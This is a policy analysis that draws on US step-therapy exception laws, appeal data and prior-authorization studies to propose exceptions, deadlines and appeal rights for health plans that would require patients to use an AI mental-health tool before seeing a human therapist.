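No published trial appears to compare a required AI step with an optional one, so the best available figures come from related settings. *Why We Should Let AI Compete in Mental Health Care*, from the advocacy group Free the People, cites unnamed surveys in which about a third of Americans said they would be comfortable sharing concerns with an AI instead of a therapist. This is weak evidence of how many would actually choose the AI.

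| Invented number | Data that would replace it | Nearest published figure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% exempt | Exemptions requested and granted, as a share of everyone seeking care | None for AI |
| AI helps 40% | Recovery among everyone sent to the AI, including those who never open it | 30% recovered after the workbook (Kampman and colleagues) |
| 20% of the rest give up | Share of those not helped who have had no human care six months later | Almost half refused the next step (Kampman and colleagues) |
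| 15% give up on the waiting list | The same measure in similar areas without the rule | 27% left before treatment, not all by choice (Yardley and colleagues) |
| 40% choose the AI | Uptake when patients can freely choose either | About a third say they would be comfortable (Free the People) |
| 1% are emergencies | Emergency visits, admissions and deaths soon after first contact, with a review of each case | None for people required to use AI |

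The mandate looks worse with the published figures than with the invented ones. The AI step helps 30% of 9,000 people, leaving 6,300, and half of those give up. Adding the 27% of exempt patients who give up brings the total to 3,420, compared with 2,700 if there were no AI step. The mandate would avoid increasing the number who give up only if no more than about 39% of the people the AI step didn't help gave up.

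These figures come from two countries and different kinds of patients, and neither study tested an AI. A good chatbot might keep people more engaged than a paper workbook. AI tools generally have dropout rates similar to those of traditional treatment, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *AI and Mental Health Care*, although engagement varies widely. But patients using the workbook also had contact with a therapist every two weeks, who could encourage them to go on to the next step if they felt discouraged.

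## Writing exceptions, deadlines and default approvals

Anyone drafting an AI-first requirement has to decide who can skip the AI, and the closest models are state laws on step therapy. At least 36 states limit step therapy, according to Route Fifty's *States struggle to help patients navigate insurance hurdle known as ‘step therapy’* (2024). Most of these laws still let insurers require a certain drug first, but make them grant exceptions on certain grounds. Tharp and Rothblatt estimate that in most states the laws apply to less than a third of the population. Their wording is still worth studying because doctors and insurers have been finding the gaps in it since at least 2010.

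### The five grounds

Louisiana's law includes all five of the usual grounds for an exception. Under the Louisiana Legislature's *Requirement for coverage of step therapy or fail first protocols; prohibitions; definitions*, the prescriber must demonstrate one of them with sound clinical evidence: the required drug is contraindicated (unsafe for this patient) or likely to harm her; the prescriber reasonably expects it not to work; she has already tried it or a similar drug without success; it is not in her best interest; or she is doing well on another drug.

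The contraindication ground for an exception keeps a coverage rule from injuring people. Only 20 states had it in law when Cantrell (2019) counted them in *Step Therapy Legislation in the States*, written for a rheumatologists' magazine. Ohio's version, in the Ohio Revised Code's *Step therapy exemption*, applies only if the drug is contraindicated for that patient under its FDA prescribing information. An earlier bill in the Ohio Legislature also covered drugs likely to cause an adverse reaction or other harm. The narrower wording doesn't protect a patient whose doctor has good reason to expect harm that the label doesn't mention.

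A general-purpose chatbot has no such label, so a payer would have to write its own list. It should include suicidal thoughts, hallucinations or delusions, signs of mania, and danger from another person. The list should name signs rather than diagnoses, because many of these patients won't have been diagnosed yet. It should also apply throughout, so if someone first mentions suicide in her third session, the software has to pass her to a person then.

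The second ground for an exception, that the drug probably won't work, spares patients a pointless trial. Ohio leaves it out. Where it exists, it is hard to use because someone has to prove a prediction. A doctor can often do this for a well-studied drug, but a patient could hardly do it for a chatbot that nobody has tested on people like her. An AI-first rule should therefore put the burden of proof on the payer. If the payer has no evidence that its system works for people who speak little English, read poorly, cannot type or have dementia, those people should be able to skip it.

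The third ground is meant to keep patients from having to fail twice on the same treatment, but states differ on what counts as the same. Louisiana accepts a failure on another drug in the same class or with the same mechanism. Ohio accepts only the required drug or an "AB-rated" one, which usually means a generic equivalent. California's law, published as Counsel Stack's *California § 1367.206*, mentions only the required drug, but its list of grounds is open-ended, so a doctor could argue from a failure on a similar drug. All three laws refer to drugs tried under a current or previous health plan, so an insurer might refuse to count free samples or a drug the patient paid for herself.

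That last gap would matter much more with AI, because a patient's only record of an earlier attempt may be a conversation she doesn't want an insurer to read. The rule should count an earlier attempt with any similar tool and accept the patient's own report of it. A payer could fairly object that a new model may succeed where an old one failed, but it could address this by counting only attempts from the past year.

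"Best interest" is the vaguest ground, but it covers harms that the others miss. Louisiana ties it to medical necessity and valid documentation, which leaves insurers plenty of room to disagree. California is more specific and treats a required drug as inappropriate if the prescriber expects it to worsen another condition, make daily activities harder, or become a significant barrier to following the treatment plan. An equivalent exception for AI would cover a woman whose partner reads her phone, or a man who is likely to give up on care if he has to start with software.

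The last ground protects patients who are stable on another drug. Cantrell explains that people who stop a biologic may not respond as well when they go back to it. Ohio's law includes this ground but lets a plan make a stable patient try a "pharmaceutical alternative" first, which The Rheumatologist's *State Step Therapy Laws* (2019) calls a loophole. The loophole probably does little harm if the phrase means another version of the same drug, but it makes the protection nearly worthless if insurers can apply the phrase to different drugs.

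Texas weakens the exception for stable patients in another way. Under Public.Law's *Tex. Ins. Code Section 1369.0546*, the doctor of a stable patient must also expect the change of drug to be ineffective or harmful. Those are already grounds for an exception, so being stable helps the patient very little.

Medicare Advantage has a simpler rule for drugs that doctors administer. A plan may apply step therapy only to patients who haven't received the drug in the past 365 days. The same approach to requiring AI first would exempt anyone who has seen a therapist for the problem in the past year. The exemption should apply even if the patient paid for the therapist herself or needs a new one because the old one retired.

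### How long the required step can last

Keeping trials short reduces the harm to patients who should have had an exception but didn't get one. Mississippi limits a step to 30 days once the prescriber deems the treatment ineffective, according to the text of the law on FindLaw. The step can last up to seven more days if the prescriber shows that the medicine needs longer to work.

Connecticut cut its limit on step therapy from 60 days to 30 in January 2024, as Reger (2023) explains in *Step Therapy in Fully Insured Commercial Health Insurance Plans in Connecticut*. After 30 days the doctor can declare the required drug ineffective, and the insurer must then pay for the prescribed one if the plan covers it. The rule is strong because the insurer has no say in whether the drug has failed.

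Louisiana allows a trial to last the "customary period" for the medication, and an insurer can extend it by up to the same period if it shows that the medicine needs more time. This suits slow-acting drugs better than a flat 30 days, but a six-week trial could become a 12-week one.

California's step therapy section does not limit the length of a trial. An older California bill would have let the doctor decide how long a trial of a pain drug should last and capped the number of failed drugs at two. Neither rule is in the current section.

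The right time limit for an AI step depends on what the AI is for. If it only sorts patients by urgency, one session is enough. If it provides treatment, four weeks seems a reasonable maximum, since treatment in the Therabot trial lasted that long. The 12 weeks of software that Lakhan proposes for migraine would be more than twice Mississippi's maximum of 37 days. In Mississippi and Connecticut, a doctor declares that a treatment has failed, but patients who are required to use a chatbot should be able to declare this themselves, and early.

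### Who may ask, and with what proof

The National Organization for Rare Disorders' table *Step Therapy Protections 9th Edition* lists who may request an exception in 32 states. In 13 of them, only the provider can. The other 19 may give patients a smaller role than the table suggests. The table says patients and providers can both make requests in California, but the state's statute requires the prescriber to submit the justification. The patient may appeal a refusal. *Section 5164.7514* of the Ohio Revised Code goes further, requiring a provider to start the request in the state's Medicaid programme.

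States also differ on how much proof is enough. In Missouri, a doctor only has to attest that the drug is necessary to save the patient's life, according to Triage Cancer's *Health Insurance*, a chart of state laws. Insurers in other states can ask for much more. Health Net's policy for California requires office chart notes, lab results or other clinical information showing that the patient meets every criterion. In 2019, California doctors told the American College of Rheumatology that the state's law hadn't reduced their paperwork. California has since rewritten the law, but insurers can still demand documents.

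Ohio makes insurers publish which drugs have a fail-first rule and what each request must include. Doctors there can check the requirements before sending a request, which should prevent some back-and-forth.

A patient should be able to request an exception to an AI step by phone or in person, because if she can request one only through the chatbot, she has to use the chatbot to avoid it. Her own statement should be enough to support the request. A relative, a receptionist or any clinician who knows her should be able to make the request for her.

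Some people would get out of the AI by saying the right words, as payers will object, but this would add less to costs than it seems. In the invented example of 10,000 people seeking therapy, 1,000 were exempt and 5,170 went on to human care. Doubling the number of exemptions would send about 370 more people to a therapist, an increase of 7%, because most of the extra 1,000 would have needed one anyway. A payer could check a sample of exceptions afterwards for abuse. If a large share of patients claim exceptions, it should also consider whether the AI is good enough.

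### Deadlines and what happens when the payer misses them

The most common deadlines are 72 hours for ordinary requests and 24 hours for urgent ones. Some states also treat a request as granted if the insurer misses the deadline. The table shows how much these rules vary.

| Place | Ordinary request | Urgent request | If the insurer doesn't answer in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Louisiana | 72 hours | 24 hours | The request is granted |
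| Texas | 72 hours | 24 hours | The request is granted |
| Colorado | 3 business days | 24 hours | The request is granted |
| Ohio | 10 calendar days | 48 hours | The request or appeal is granted |
| Puerto Rico | 72 hours (36 for controlled drugs) | No separate deadline | The patient gets a 30-day supply |
| Mississippi | "Expeditiously" | No separate deadline | No stated consequence |

(The entries for Colorado and Puerto Rico, and the Texas urgent deadline, come from Triage Cancer.)

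These differences can add a week to a patient's wait. If a doctor sends an ordinary request at 5 p.m. on a Friday, a Louisiana insurer has until 5 p.m. on Monday, while an Ohio insurer has until the Monday after that.

The deadline also depends on when the count starts. In Nebraska, an insurer has five calendar days from receiving "complete, clinically relevant written documentation", according to Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Nebraska's *Step Therapy Reform Act*. An insurer that finds the file incomplete can argue that the five days haven't begun. Louisiana counts from when the request arrives, which is harder to manipulate.

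Default approval is worth having because insurers otherwise lose nothing by delaying, but legislators can easily bargain it away. A draft Louisiana bill set the same deadlines for requests and appeals, but the enacted deadlines and default approval cover only requests. A Mississippi bill would have granted both requests and appeals when the insurer missed its deadline. It died in committee in March 2024, according to LegiScan's *MS HB1602* (2024).

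The same thing seems to have happened in California in 2026. The May version of the California Assembly's *AB 1887* (2026) would have banned step therapy for rare-disease drugs and automatically approved a prescription if the insurer took more than 30 days. The bill became law in September. The official digest, in CalMatters' *AB 1887* (2026), includes a 30-day deadline but not the ban or the automatic approval. According to the digest, the deadline applies only to drugs that are the only approved treatment for the disease. A willful violation is a crime, but prosecuting an insurer won't get a patient her drug quickly.

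Insurers reasonably object to default approval for drugs because an unreviewed prescription might be unsafe. That objection is much weaker when the rule requires patients to try AI first, because if an insurer misses its deadline and a patient sees a therapist she didn't need, the result is a wasted appointment.

Default approval doesn't help, though, when the insurer refuses quickly or when nobody sends the request. And while a pharmacy can usually fill a prescription soon after approval, a patient excused from the AI may just join a waiting list. An AI-first rule should therefore require the payer to book the appointment and give the patient the place on the list she would have had if she had asked for a human on the first day.

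Some patients can't wait even 24 hours. Mississippi Medicaid's 72-hour emergency supply of medication is a useful model for them. In one of the programme's plans, pharmacists can enter the override without phoning anyone, even when the claim was rejected because of step therapy (Mississippi Division of Medicaid, 2022). The equivalent for an AI step would let a receptionist or nurse book one human appointment immediately and settle coverage later. A patient who mentions suicide should get that appointment without having to request anything.

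### Appeals and renewals

In Louisiana, an insurer that refuses an exception must give the reason, name a covered alternative if there is one, and explain how to appeal. In Ohio, the appeal is between the prescriber and a "clinical peer". If they still disagree, the patient can ask for an external review where state law provides for one.

External review matters more when the payer also chose the AI, because granting an exception means admitting that the product doesn't suit everyone. The reviewer should have no financial tie to the payer or the software company, and software should not make the refusal. An Illinois bill in LegiScan's *Bill Text* allows insurers to use algorithms when they review medical necessity, but only a clinical peer may decide against the patient. The same rule would work well here, and the patient should see a human while she waits for the result.

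A patient whose exception expires may have to start over. Under CVS Caremark's (2025) policy for Mississippi, an approval lasts 12 months or another "appropriate duration", so someone with a lifelong illness may have to ask again every year. Changing insurers is a bigger risk. According to Triage Cancer, Florida bars a new insurer from making a patient repeat a step she has already completed, but only if her previous insurer paid for the drug in the past 90 days. Someone who was uninsured for four months would lose that protection. Ohio's protection for stable patients is broader because it applies whichever plan covered the patient when she got the drug.

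An exception to an AI step should last as long as the patient needs care for the same problem. Some reasons for an exception, such as deafness or an intellectual disability, don't expire, and the payer should record those permanently. It should also give the patient written confirmation to show her next insurer.

### Rules that nobody has to request

Case-by-case exceptions work only if someone knows about them and asks. Illinois avoided this problem by banning step therapy in the plans it regulates. The governor signed the ban into law on July 10, 2024, as part of the Health Care Protection Act, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2024). It replaced a process that allowed exceptions on three grounds.

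The ban covers individual, student and fully insured employer plans, along with state employee and local government plans, according to Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Illinois' *Illinois House Bill 5395* (2025). Medicaid plans are exempt when a drug is not on the state's preferred list, according to Triage Cancer. Insurers can still review whether a treatment is medically necessary, but the Illinois General Assembly's *General standards for use of utilization review criteria* requires them to use recent criteria from an outside body, such as a nonprofit professional association. That should make it harder for insurers to use these reviews to bring back a required step.

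A ban is simple to explain and enforce, but it gives up savings where the cheaper drug is a safe place to start, as bevacizumab was in Protocol AC. An equivalent ban for AI would let payers offer the software to everyone but not require anyone to use it.

Other states exempt whole conditions. Mississippi banned step therapy for stage-four metastatic cancer in 2024. The ban was due to lapse in June 2026, but the legislature made it permanent, according to the Mississippi Insurance Department's *Step Therapy Prohibition for Stage Four Metastatic Cancer* (2026). Louisiana has a similar exemption, but it doesn't apply when the preferred drug has the same active ingredient as the prescribed one and has proved equally effective. That limit seems sensible, since a generic doesn't delay the patient's treatment.

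Exemptions for mental illness are closer to the AI case. Connecticut banned step therapy for schizophrenia, major depression and bipolar disorder, but only from January 2024 to January 1, 2027, according to Counsel Stack's *Connecticut § 38a-544*. Arkansas exempts antipsychotics for psychosis and serious mental illness, and Maine requires insurers to grant exceptions for drugs that treat serious mental illness.

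These exemptions can be cheap. The California Health Benefits Review Program's *Analysis of California Assembly Bill 1970 Mental Health or Substance Use Disorders* (2026) estimated the effect of ending step therapy for such drugs. The bill would have applied to 22.8 million people, but only about 300 would have switched from a generic to a branded drug. Premiums would have risen by $2.44 million in total, or about 11 cents a year per person covered. But the analysts expected no effect on public health, partly because so few people would change drugs. The bill stalled in committee in August 2026, according to CalMatters' *AB 1970* (2026).

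Exempting therapy patients from an AI step would cost more, because depression and anxiety are the main reasons people seek therapy. An exemption for major depression could cover a large share of the people the rule was written for. A payer could start by exempting, without requiring a request, groups it can identify from its own records, such as children, women who have recently given birth, and anyone who left a psychiatric hospital in the past few months.

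Texas tried a third approach, which exempts doctors instead of patients. Under its "gold card" law, if an insurer approves at least 90% of a doctor's requests for a particular service, the doctor no longer needs that insurer's approval for it. The idea is attractive because it removes paperwork that changes little. However, only about 3% of doctors qualified, according to early figures from the state insurance department. Each insurer counts each service separately, so many doctors make too few requests of any one kind to qualify.

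A payer could issue a similar gold card to family doctors whose referrals to therapy are usually sound, and let their patients skip the AI. It should count all of a doctor's referrals together, to avoid the problem in Texas. But a gold card doesn't help patients who have no regular doctor, so it can only supplement the other exceptions.

### A specimen clause

This clause is for a plan that requires members to use an AI system before it covers a therapist. The time periods are starting points, and a payer should adjust them once it has data on which members give up.

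1. **Grounds.** A member may see a clinician without using the AI system, or stop using it at any time, if any of these applies:
   - The member, another person or the system reports signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, mania or abuse.
   - Language, disability, reading difficulty, or the lack of a private device or place makes the system hard to use.
   - The member has tried this or a similar tool for the same problem in the past 12 months without enough benefit.
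   - The member has seen a clinician for the same problem in the past 12 months, whoever paid.
   - The member, or a clinician who knows the member, expects the system to make the problem worse or lead the member to give up on care.
   - The member is under 18, or left a psychiatric hospital in the past 90 days. The plan applies this ground without a request.
2. **Requests.** The member, or anyone helping the member, may ask by phone, in person or in writing, in any language. The plan must accept the member's own statement as proof and may not require a diagnosis or medical records.
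3. **Deadlines.** If there are signs of immediate danger, the plan must connect the member to a clinician at once, without a request. It must decide other urgent requests within 24 hours and all remaining requests and appeals within 72 hours. Time runs from when the plan receives the request, even if information is missing.
4. **Default approval.** If the plan misses a deadline, the exception is granted. Within one business day of any approval, the plan must book an appointment and tell the member when it is. The member's place on any waiting list dates from the first contact with the plan.
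5. **Refusals and appeals.** Only a licensed clinician may refuse a request, and must give written reasons and instructions for appealing. A clinician with no financial tie to the plan or the system's supplier must decide the appeal. The plan must cover visits to a clinician until then.
6. **Time limit.** The required step ends when the member says that the system is not helping, and in any case after 28 days.
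7. **Duration.** An exception lasts for as long as the member needs care for the same problem, including after the plan renews. The plan must honour an exception that a previous payer granted.

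## Checking whether exception laws reach patients and change care

Most states now make insurers let some patients skip a required drug, but almost nobody has checked whether these laws help. In 2018, Washington's legislature asked its research institute for rigorous evidence that step therapy exceptions improve health or prevent adverse events. Westley searched and found no studies of exceptions, although 23 states already had laws on them. No evaluation seems to have appeared since.

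States mostly study these laws before passing them. The Minnesota Department of Commerce, for instance, has evaluated a bill to ban step therapy for insulin. The California Health Benefits Review Program (CHBRP), a university group that analyses insurance bills for the state legislature, has looked at exceptions several times. *Analysis of California Assembly Bill 374* (2015) and a later analysis (CHBRP, 2017) both found too little evidence to judge whether exceptions affect health.

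An exception law can fail to help a patient either because it doesn't apply to her plan or because it applies but doesn't change her care. There is decent evidence on the first problem and very little on the second.

### Who the laws cover

In *Do patients benefit from legislation regulating step therapy?* (2021), Tharp and Rothblatt audited the laws of 29 states. Both work for the Global Healthy Living Foundation, a patient advocacy group funded partly by drug companies. They want a federal law, which gives them a reason to stress the weaknesses of state laws. But they concede that payers use step therapy millions of times a year without harming patients, and anyone can check most of their findings against the statutes.

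Only six of the 29 states accepted all the usual reasons for an exception. In nine states, insurers did not have to respond to a request, and in ten, nobody could appeal a refusal. States have since closed some of these gaps. California, whose law Tharp and Rothblatt ranked among the three weakest, passed a new law in October 2021, according to LegiScan's *CA AB347*. Kentucky and New Mexico closed loopholes in their laws in 2024, Route Fifty reports.

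The number of states with exception laws also rose, from 23 in 2019 to 34 at the time of the Crohn's & Colitis Foundation's survey, *Healthcare Access for Patients With Inflammatory Bowel Disease in the United States*, and to at least 36 in 2024. In the survey, 80% of respondents lived in a state with a law, but many may have had plans that the law didn't cover.

Healio's *Step therapy legislation 'lacks teeth' to defend patient access to doctor-prescribed drugs* (2021) reported the audit's most quoted finding, that these laws protect less than 10% of patients. That figure is too low because it leaves out workers whose employers buy insurance for them, and most of the laws apply to those workers. The table compares this figure with broader estimates.

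| Source | Who it counts | Share of a state's population |
|---|---|---|
| Tharp and Rothblatt, narrow count | Mainly people who buy their own insurance | 2–10% |
| Tharp and Rothblatt, broad count | Also workers whose employers buy insurance, in 22 states whose laws leave out Medicaid | At most 19–34% |
| Tharp and Rothblatt, broad count | The same, plus Medicaid, in seven states whose laws include it | 14–55% |
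| CHBRP, a 2020 bill | Californians with state-regulated insurance, without Medicaid | 34% |
| CHBRP, a 2015 bill | Californians with state-regulated insurance, with Medicaid | 65% |

The 34% is calculated from CHBRP's enrollment figures and matches Tharp and Rothblatt's broad estimate for California. At least in a large state, then, a third is a better estimate than a tenth of the share of people a law can reach if it leaves out Medicaid. The share may be lower in other states because an insured plan follows the law of the state where the insurer issued it. A patient in a state with a strong law may have no protection if her employer is based in a state without one.

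Legislators who want exception laws to reach more people can do the most by including Medicaid. Including it also matters for an AI-first requirement, since people on low incomes are the least able to pay for a therapist themselves while they dispute the plan's decision.

### Why state law stops at self-funded plans

The largest group that state laws miss is workers in self-funded plans, where the employer pays the claims itself instead of buying insurance. In 2019, 61% of workers with employer coverage were in such a plan, according to a KFF survey that Tharp and Rothblatt cite. (Route Fifty puts it at 65% of Americans, but that is probably the share of covered workers.)

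These plans are exempt from state law because of the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), a federal law that overrides state laws on employers' benefit plans. ERISA's "savings clause" lets states regulate insurance, but its "deemer clause" bars them from treating a self-funded plan as insurance. A state can therefore regulate the policy that an employer buys, but not the plan of an employer that pays its own claims.

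Suppose two sisters in Ohio have the same disease and carry cards from the same insurer. One works for a small firm that buys its insurance. The other works for a hospital chain that pays its own claims and hires the insurer to process them. If the insurer ignores an ordinary exception request for more than ten days, the first sister's request counts as granted, but the second sister has no such right under Ohio law. Their cards may look identical, and Tharp and Rothblatt doubt that insurers will tell patients about the difference without being asked.

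A state law creating exceptions to AI-first requirements would have the same limit. It would not reach most of the largest employers, because 86% of those with over 5,000 workers self-fund their health plans.

Only Congress can close this gap for drugs, and members have been trying since 2017. The Safe Step Act would amend ERISA to require employers' plans, including self-funded ones, to offer an exceptions process. The 2019 version, which Tharp and Rothblatt describe, allowed exceptions on grounds much like those in state laws and gave plans three days to answer a request, or 24 hours in an emergency. It had 150 sponsors in the House, about a third of them Republicans, but did not become law.

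Senators from both parties introduced the current version, *S. 2903* (2025), in September 2025, and House members introduced a companion bill (2025) the next day. The Senate health committee held a hearing in March 2026, according to the *U.S. Legislative Tracker* run by IFEBP, a benefits association. Neither chamber appears to have passed the bill as of early December 2026. If both don't pass it before this Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

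The act would not help a worker whose health plan made her use a chatbot before getting human care. Its official title limits it to "any medication step therapy protocol", so Congress would have to pass a broader law to cover AI.

### What happened when states banned prior authorization

Nobody has properly tested exception laws, but a good study examined a stronger measure. Between 2015 and 2022, 19 states newly barred private insurers from requiring prior authorization for buprenorphine, a drug for opioid addiction. Patients who stop taking it early are more likely to relapse, overdose and die, so an obstacle between refills can be dangerous.

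*State Prior Authorization Prohibitions and Buprenorphine Retention Among Privately Insured Patients* (Hu, Kapadia and colleagues, 2026) used insurance claims to follow 22,946 adults who started buprenorphine. Like the Maine bipolar study, it used difference-in-differences to compare states that passed a ban on prior authorization for the drug with states that had not. It left out self-funded plans, so it covers only people whose plans the bans could reach.

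Overall, 30.4% of patients stayed on buprenorphine for at least 180 days, the recommended minimum. The bans raised that share by an estimated 0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −5.0 to 5.5), which is effectively zero. However, the interval doesn't rule out a useful improvement, since an extra 5.5 patients in every hundred would be an increase of nearly a fifth.

Hu and colleagues found that the share of patients who stayed in treatment for 60 days rose by 5.4 percentage points after a ban (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 10.5). They found no significant change at 30 days. They also tested several definitions of a gap in treatment, so a single positive result could be due to chance.

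The results may be weak because insurers ignored the bans. Hu and colleagues had no data on which plans required authorization, because private insurers' rules are hard to obtain. States that can't see those rules would also have trouble enforcing a ban on them. Federal reporting rules that start in 2027 won't help much, since they leave out drugs and most private plans.

Many of the bans were also partial. By 2021, 19 states had banned prior authorization for at least one addiction medication, but only eight had banned it for every form of buprenorphine. *Prior authorization restrictions on medications for opioid use disorder*, a review of state laws up to 2019, found two states whose bans applied only to the first five days of treatment and one whose ban applied only to the first 30 days.

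Patients may have run into other barriers. Insurers can require drug tests or counselling, or limit how much of a drug they will pay for. Documents from some pharmacy benefit managers limit buprenorphine, commonly to 30 or 90 days, after which the doctor needs authorization. These limits could explain why a ban might help patients stay for 60 days but not for 180.

The most serious problem may be the choice of outcome. Hu and colleagues measured retention only among people who had already filled a first prescription. In the Medicare lottery study, restrictions mostly kept new patients from starting a drug, so a ban on restrictions could help mostly by letting more patients start, and a study of retention would miss that benefit.

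A ban could lower the retention rate while helping more people. Suppose 100 people start treatment without a ban and 30 of them stay for six months. With a ban, 120 people start, and four of the extra 20 stay. The number who stay rises from 30 to 34, but the rate falls from 30% to 28%.

### Why Medicare's ban may have worked better

In 2018, Medicare announced that it would not approve any drug plan that required authorization for buprenorphine more than once a year. The share of plans requiring it fell from 87.5% in 2017 to 3.5% in 2019 for the branded drug, and from 95.8% to 0.1% for the generic. Use of the drug then rose significantly, according to research that Hu and colleagues describe.

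This supports the explanation that weak enforcement limits state bans. Medicare sees each plan's list of covered drugs and restrictions, and can refuse to approve it. A state that relies on complaints usually learns of a violation only if a patient or doctor knows the law and has time to complain.

Results from Medicaid are harder to explain this way. Two studies found no significant change in buprenorphine use after states removed the requirement from their Medicaid programmes, except in Illinois. States have more control over Medicaid than over private insurers, so widespread non-compliance seems less likely there. Some Medicaid patients may have faced other barriers, such as a shortage of doctors willing to prescribe the drug.

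The Medicare and Medicaid studies also measured total use, so they can't show whether any change came from more people starting treatment or from people staying on it longer. Hu's study measured only staying on treatment, so the three sets of results contradict each other less than they seem to.

If a plan requires patients to use AI before human care, a regulator should check the plan's rules before anyone enrolls. The regulator should see how a patient gets past the AI and test that process, instead of accepting a statement that the plan complies.

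### How little a new law may add

California's forecasts show that even an exception law that looks strong can have little effect. The bill in *Analysis of California Assembly Bill 2144* (2020) required insurers to grant exceptions on the usual grounds, answer requests within 72 hours (24 if urgent), and treat a missed deadline as approval. It also barred them from making new members repeat a step.

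CHBRP expected insurers to grant 544 more exceptions a year, a 0.87% increase from 62,806. This would cost $721,000 a year, or about five cents for each person the bill covered and roughly $1,300 for each extra exception.

The effect was so small because 91.7% of enrollees were already in plans that met all the bill's terms. The other 1.1 million were in plans that made some new members repeat a step but otherwise complied. Yet Tharp and Rothblatt found none of the usual grounds for an exception in California law at the time. Insurers there seem to have offered these exceptions without a statute that listed them.

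As introduced in 2015, that law would have made insurers grant exceptions in five circumstances. CHBRP expected the number granted to rise from 8.7 to 9.0 per 1,000 people, at a cost of $10.8 million a year. Tharp and Rothblatt found none of those circumstances in the final law, so legislators apparently removed them before it passed. Comparing a bill with the final law before citing a forecast would catch changes like this.

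Based on the figures in CHBRP's *Analysis of California Assembly Bill 1970* (2026), a ban on step therapy for serious mental illness and addiction would have added about $8,100 in premiums for each patient who switched to a branded drug. A ban on step therapy for a few expensive drugs can therefore cost more per patient than a general exception law, although both costs are very small when spread over everyone insured.

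These are forecasts, and nobody seems to have compared them with what happened later. CHBRP also judged plans by their terms of coverage. A plan can include every exception in its terms and still require so many documents that doctors don't request them, and patients who gave up wouldn't be included in the forecasts.

The low cost weakens the objection that exceptions would undo the savings from the rule. But the forecasts are little help in estimating how many people would need exceptions from an AI step. California's insurers had years of practice in granting exceptions for drugs, whereas a payer with a new AI-first requirement would have no such experience.

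### Appeals work for the few who make them

Data on appeals is much better than data on exceptions. A 2024 federal rule made many payers publish their denial rates, and in August 2026 KFF analysed the 2025 figures from 14 insurers with about 71 million members. The table combines the denial rates in MedCity News (2026) with the appeal results in Becker's *Where prior authorization stands*.

| Type of plan | Requests denied | Appealed denials that the insurer overturned |
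|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| Affordable Care Act marketplace | 18% | 43% |

Appeals were rare in all three markets. The Medicare Advantage results look worse for patients than those KFF reported for 2024, but KFF used different data, so the difference may not reflect a real change.

The 2024 figures show how much depends on the decision to appeal. Of every 1,000 denials in Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appealed 115 and won about 93, at least in part. The 885 they didn't appeal were probably weaker cases on average, but if even one in five would have succeeded, appealing them all would have overturned another 177 denials, almost twice as many as were actually overturned.

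A payer could check its unchallenged denials by sending a random sample to an independent reviewer each year. If the reviewer overturned many of them, the payer would know it was saving money on care it should have covered. Waiting for patients to appeal more often will take a long time, because the share of denials they appeal rose only from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024.

The Commonwealth Fund's interviews showed that some people don't appeal because they don't know they can. Step therapy exceptions are probably even less familiar than appeals, though no survey seems to have asked about them. To use an exception, a patient has to know that it exists, whether her plan is self-funded, and which state's law applies. Triage Cancer publishes a chart of state laws, warns that some of the laws may not apply to self-funded plans, and refers readers to separate instructions for finding out what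 kind of plan they have.

A patient who must use an AI system first has no doctor's office to tell her the rules, so the AI should tell her at the start of every session that she can ask for a human and how to do so.

### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The table ranks the main safeguards by how strong the evidence is that they change decisions or care. No study shows that any of them improves health.

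| Safeguard | Where it exists | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| A ban that a regulator checks before approving a plan | Medicare drug plans, for buprenorphine | Fairly good: the requirement almost disappeared and use of the drug rose |
| A right to appeal | Most types of plan | Good for those who appeal, since many denials are overturned, but few people do |
| A ban in state law | Many states for addiction drugs, and Illinois for step therapy in general | Weak: no clear gain in six-month retention, and Illinois's ban is too new to judge |
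| Exceptions on stated grounds | At least 36 states | None on the effect of the laws, though insurers grant many exceptions |
| Deadlines and default approval | Some states | None |
| Voluntary promises by insurers | A national pledge from 2025 | None, and some insurers have already held back |

Default approval may deserve a higher rank than the evidence alone supports, because it is the only safeguard here that penalizes the insurer for delay. But it probably affects few requests, since the median response time in KFF's 2025 data was about one day, well within a 72-hour deadline. Default approval would mainly help patients whose requests go missing or take unusually long, and the median doesn't show how many of them there are.

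Voluntary promises rank lowest because a company can drop them when they become inconvenient. *Insurers Hedge on Trump-Backed Pledge To Improve Denials Process* (Sausser and Rayasam, 2026) reports that within a year of the 2025 pledge, some insurers declined to sign an update to it.

An AI-first rule that copies these exceptions and deadlines would therefore include safeguards that many legislatures have adopted but nobody has tested. They are still worth including, because they cost little and the harm they aim to prevent could be serious. But it would be wrong to defend a mandate by claiming that its exceptions have worked for drugs.

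States could test their exception laws fairly cheaply by using workers in self-funded plans, which these laws can't reach, as a comparison group. These workers live in the same towns as workers in insured plans and often see the same doctors. Suppose that, after a new law, the share of patients in insured plans who get their prescribed drug within 30 days of a rejection rises from 40% to 46%. If the share in self-funded plans rises from 40% to 43% over the same period, the law probably accounts for about three of the six points. The true effect could be larger, because an insurer that runs both kinds of plan may apply the new rules to everyone.

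## Applying current law to an AI-first requirement

Suppose a health plan won't cover a therapist until a member completes four AI sessions. Most exception laws for drugs would not help that member, because the plan isn't restricting a drug. No court appears to have considered such a rule, so its legality depends on how judges and regulators would interpret laws mostly written for other purposes.

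Many of the new AI laws arguably don't cover an AI-first requirement, because they regulate who may provide therapy or how an insurer refuses a request. The strongest legal obstacle to one is probably the 2008 federal law on mental health parity.

### Laws on AI therapy

The table covers five state laws and a California bill that the governor vetoed.

| Law | Whom it binds | In force | Do screening or wellness tools escape it? |
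|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado HB26-1139 | Insurers, Medicaid and the state's children's health plan | January 1, 2027 | Wellness tools probably do; screening is unclear |
| Colorado HB26-1195 | Therapists, and anyone who presents AI as therapy | August 2026 | Many do, if they don't diagnose or treat |
| Illinois, 2025 act | Anyone who offers therapy to the public | August 1, 2025 | Only public self-help and educational materials clearly do |
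| Nevada AB 406 | AI suppliers and therapists | July 1, 2025 | General-purpose chatbots may |
| Vermont Act 156 | Companies and mental health professionals | June 17, 2026 | Tools that make no clinical decisions may |
| California SB 903 | Anyone providing or facilitating therapy | Vetoed | Screening would have needed a professional's approval |

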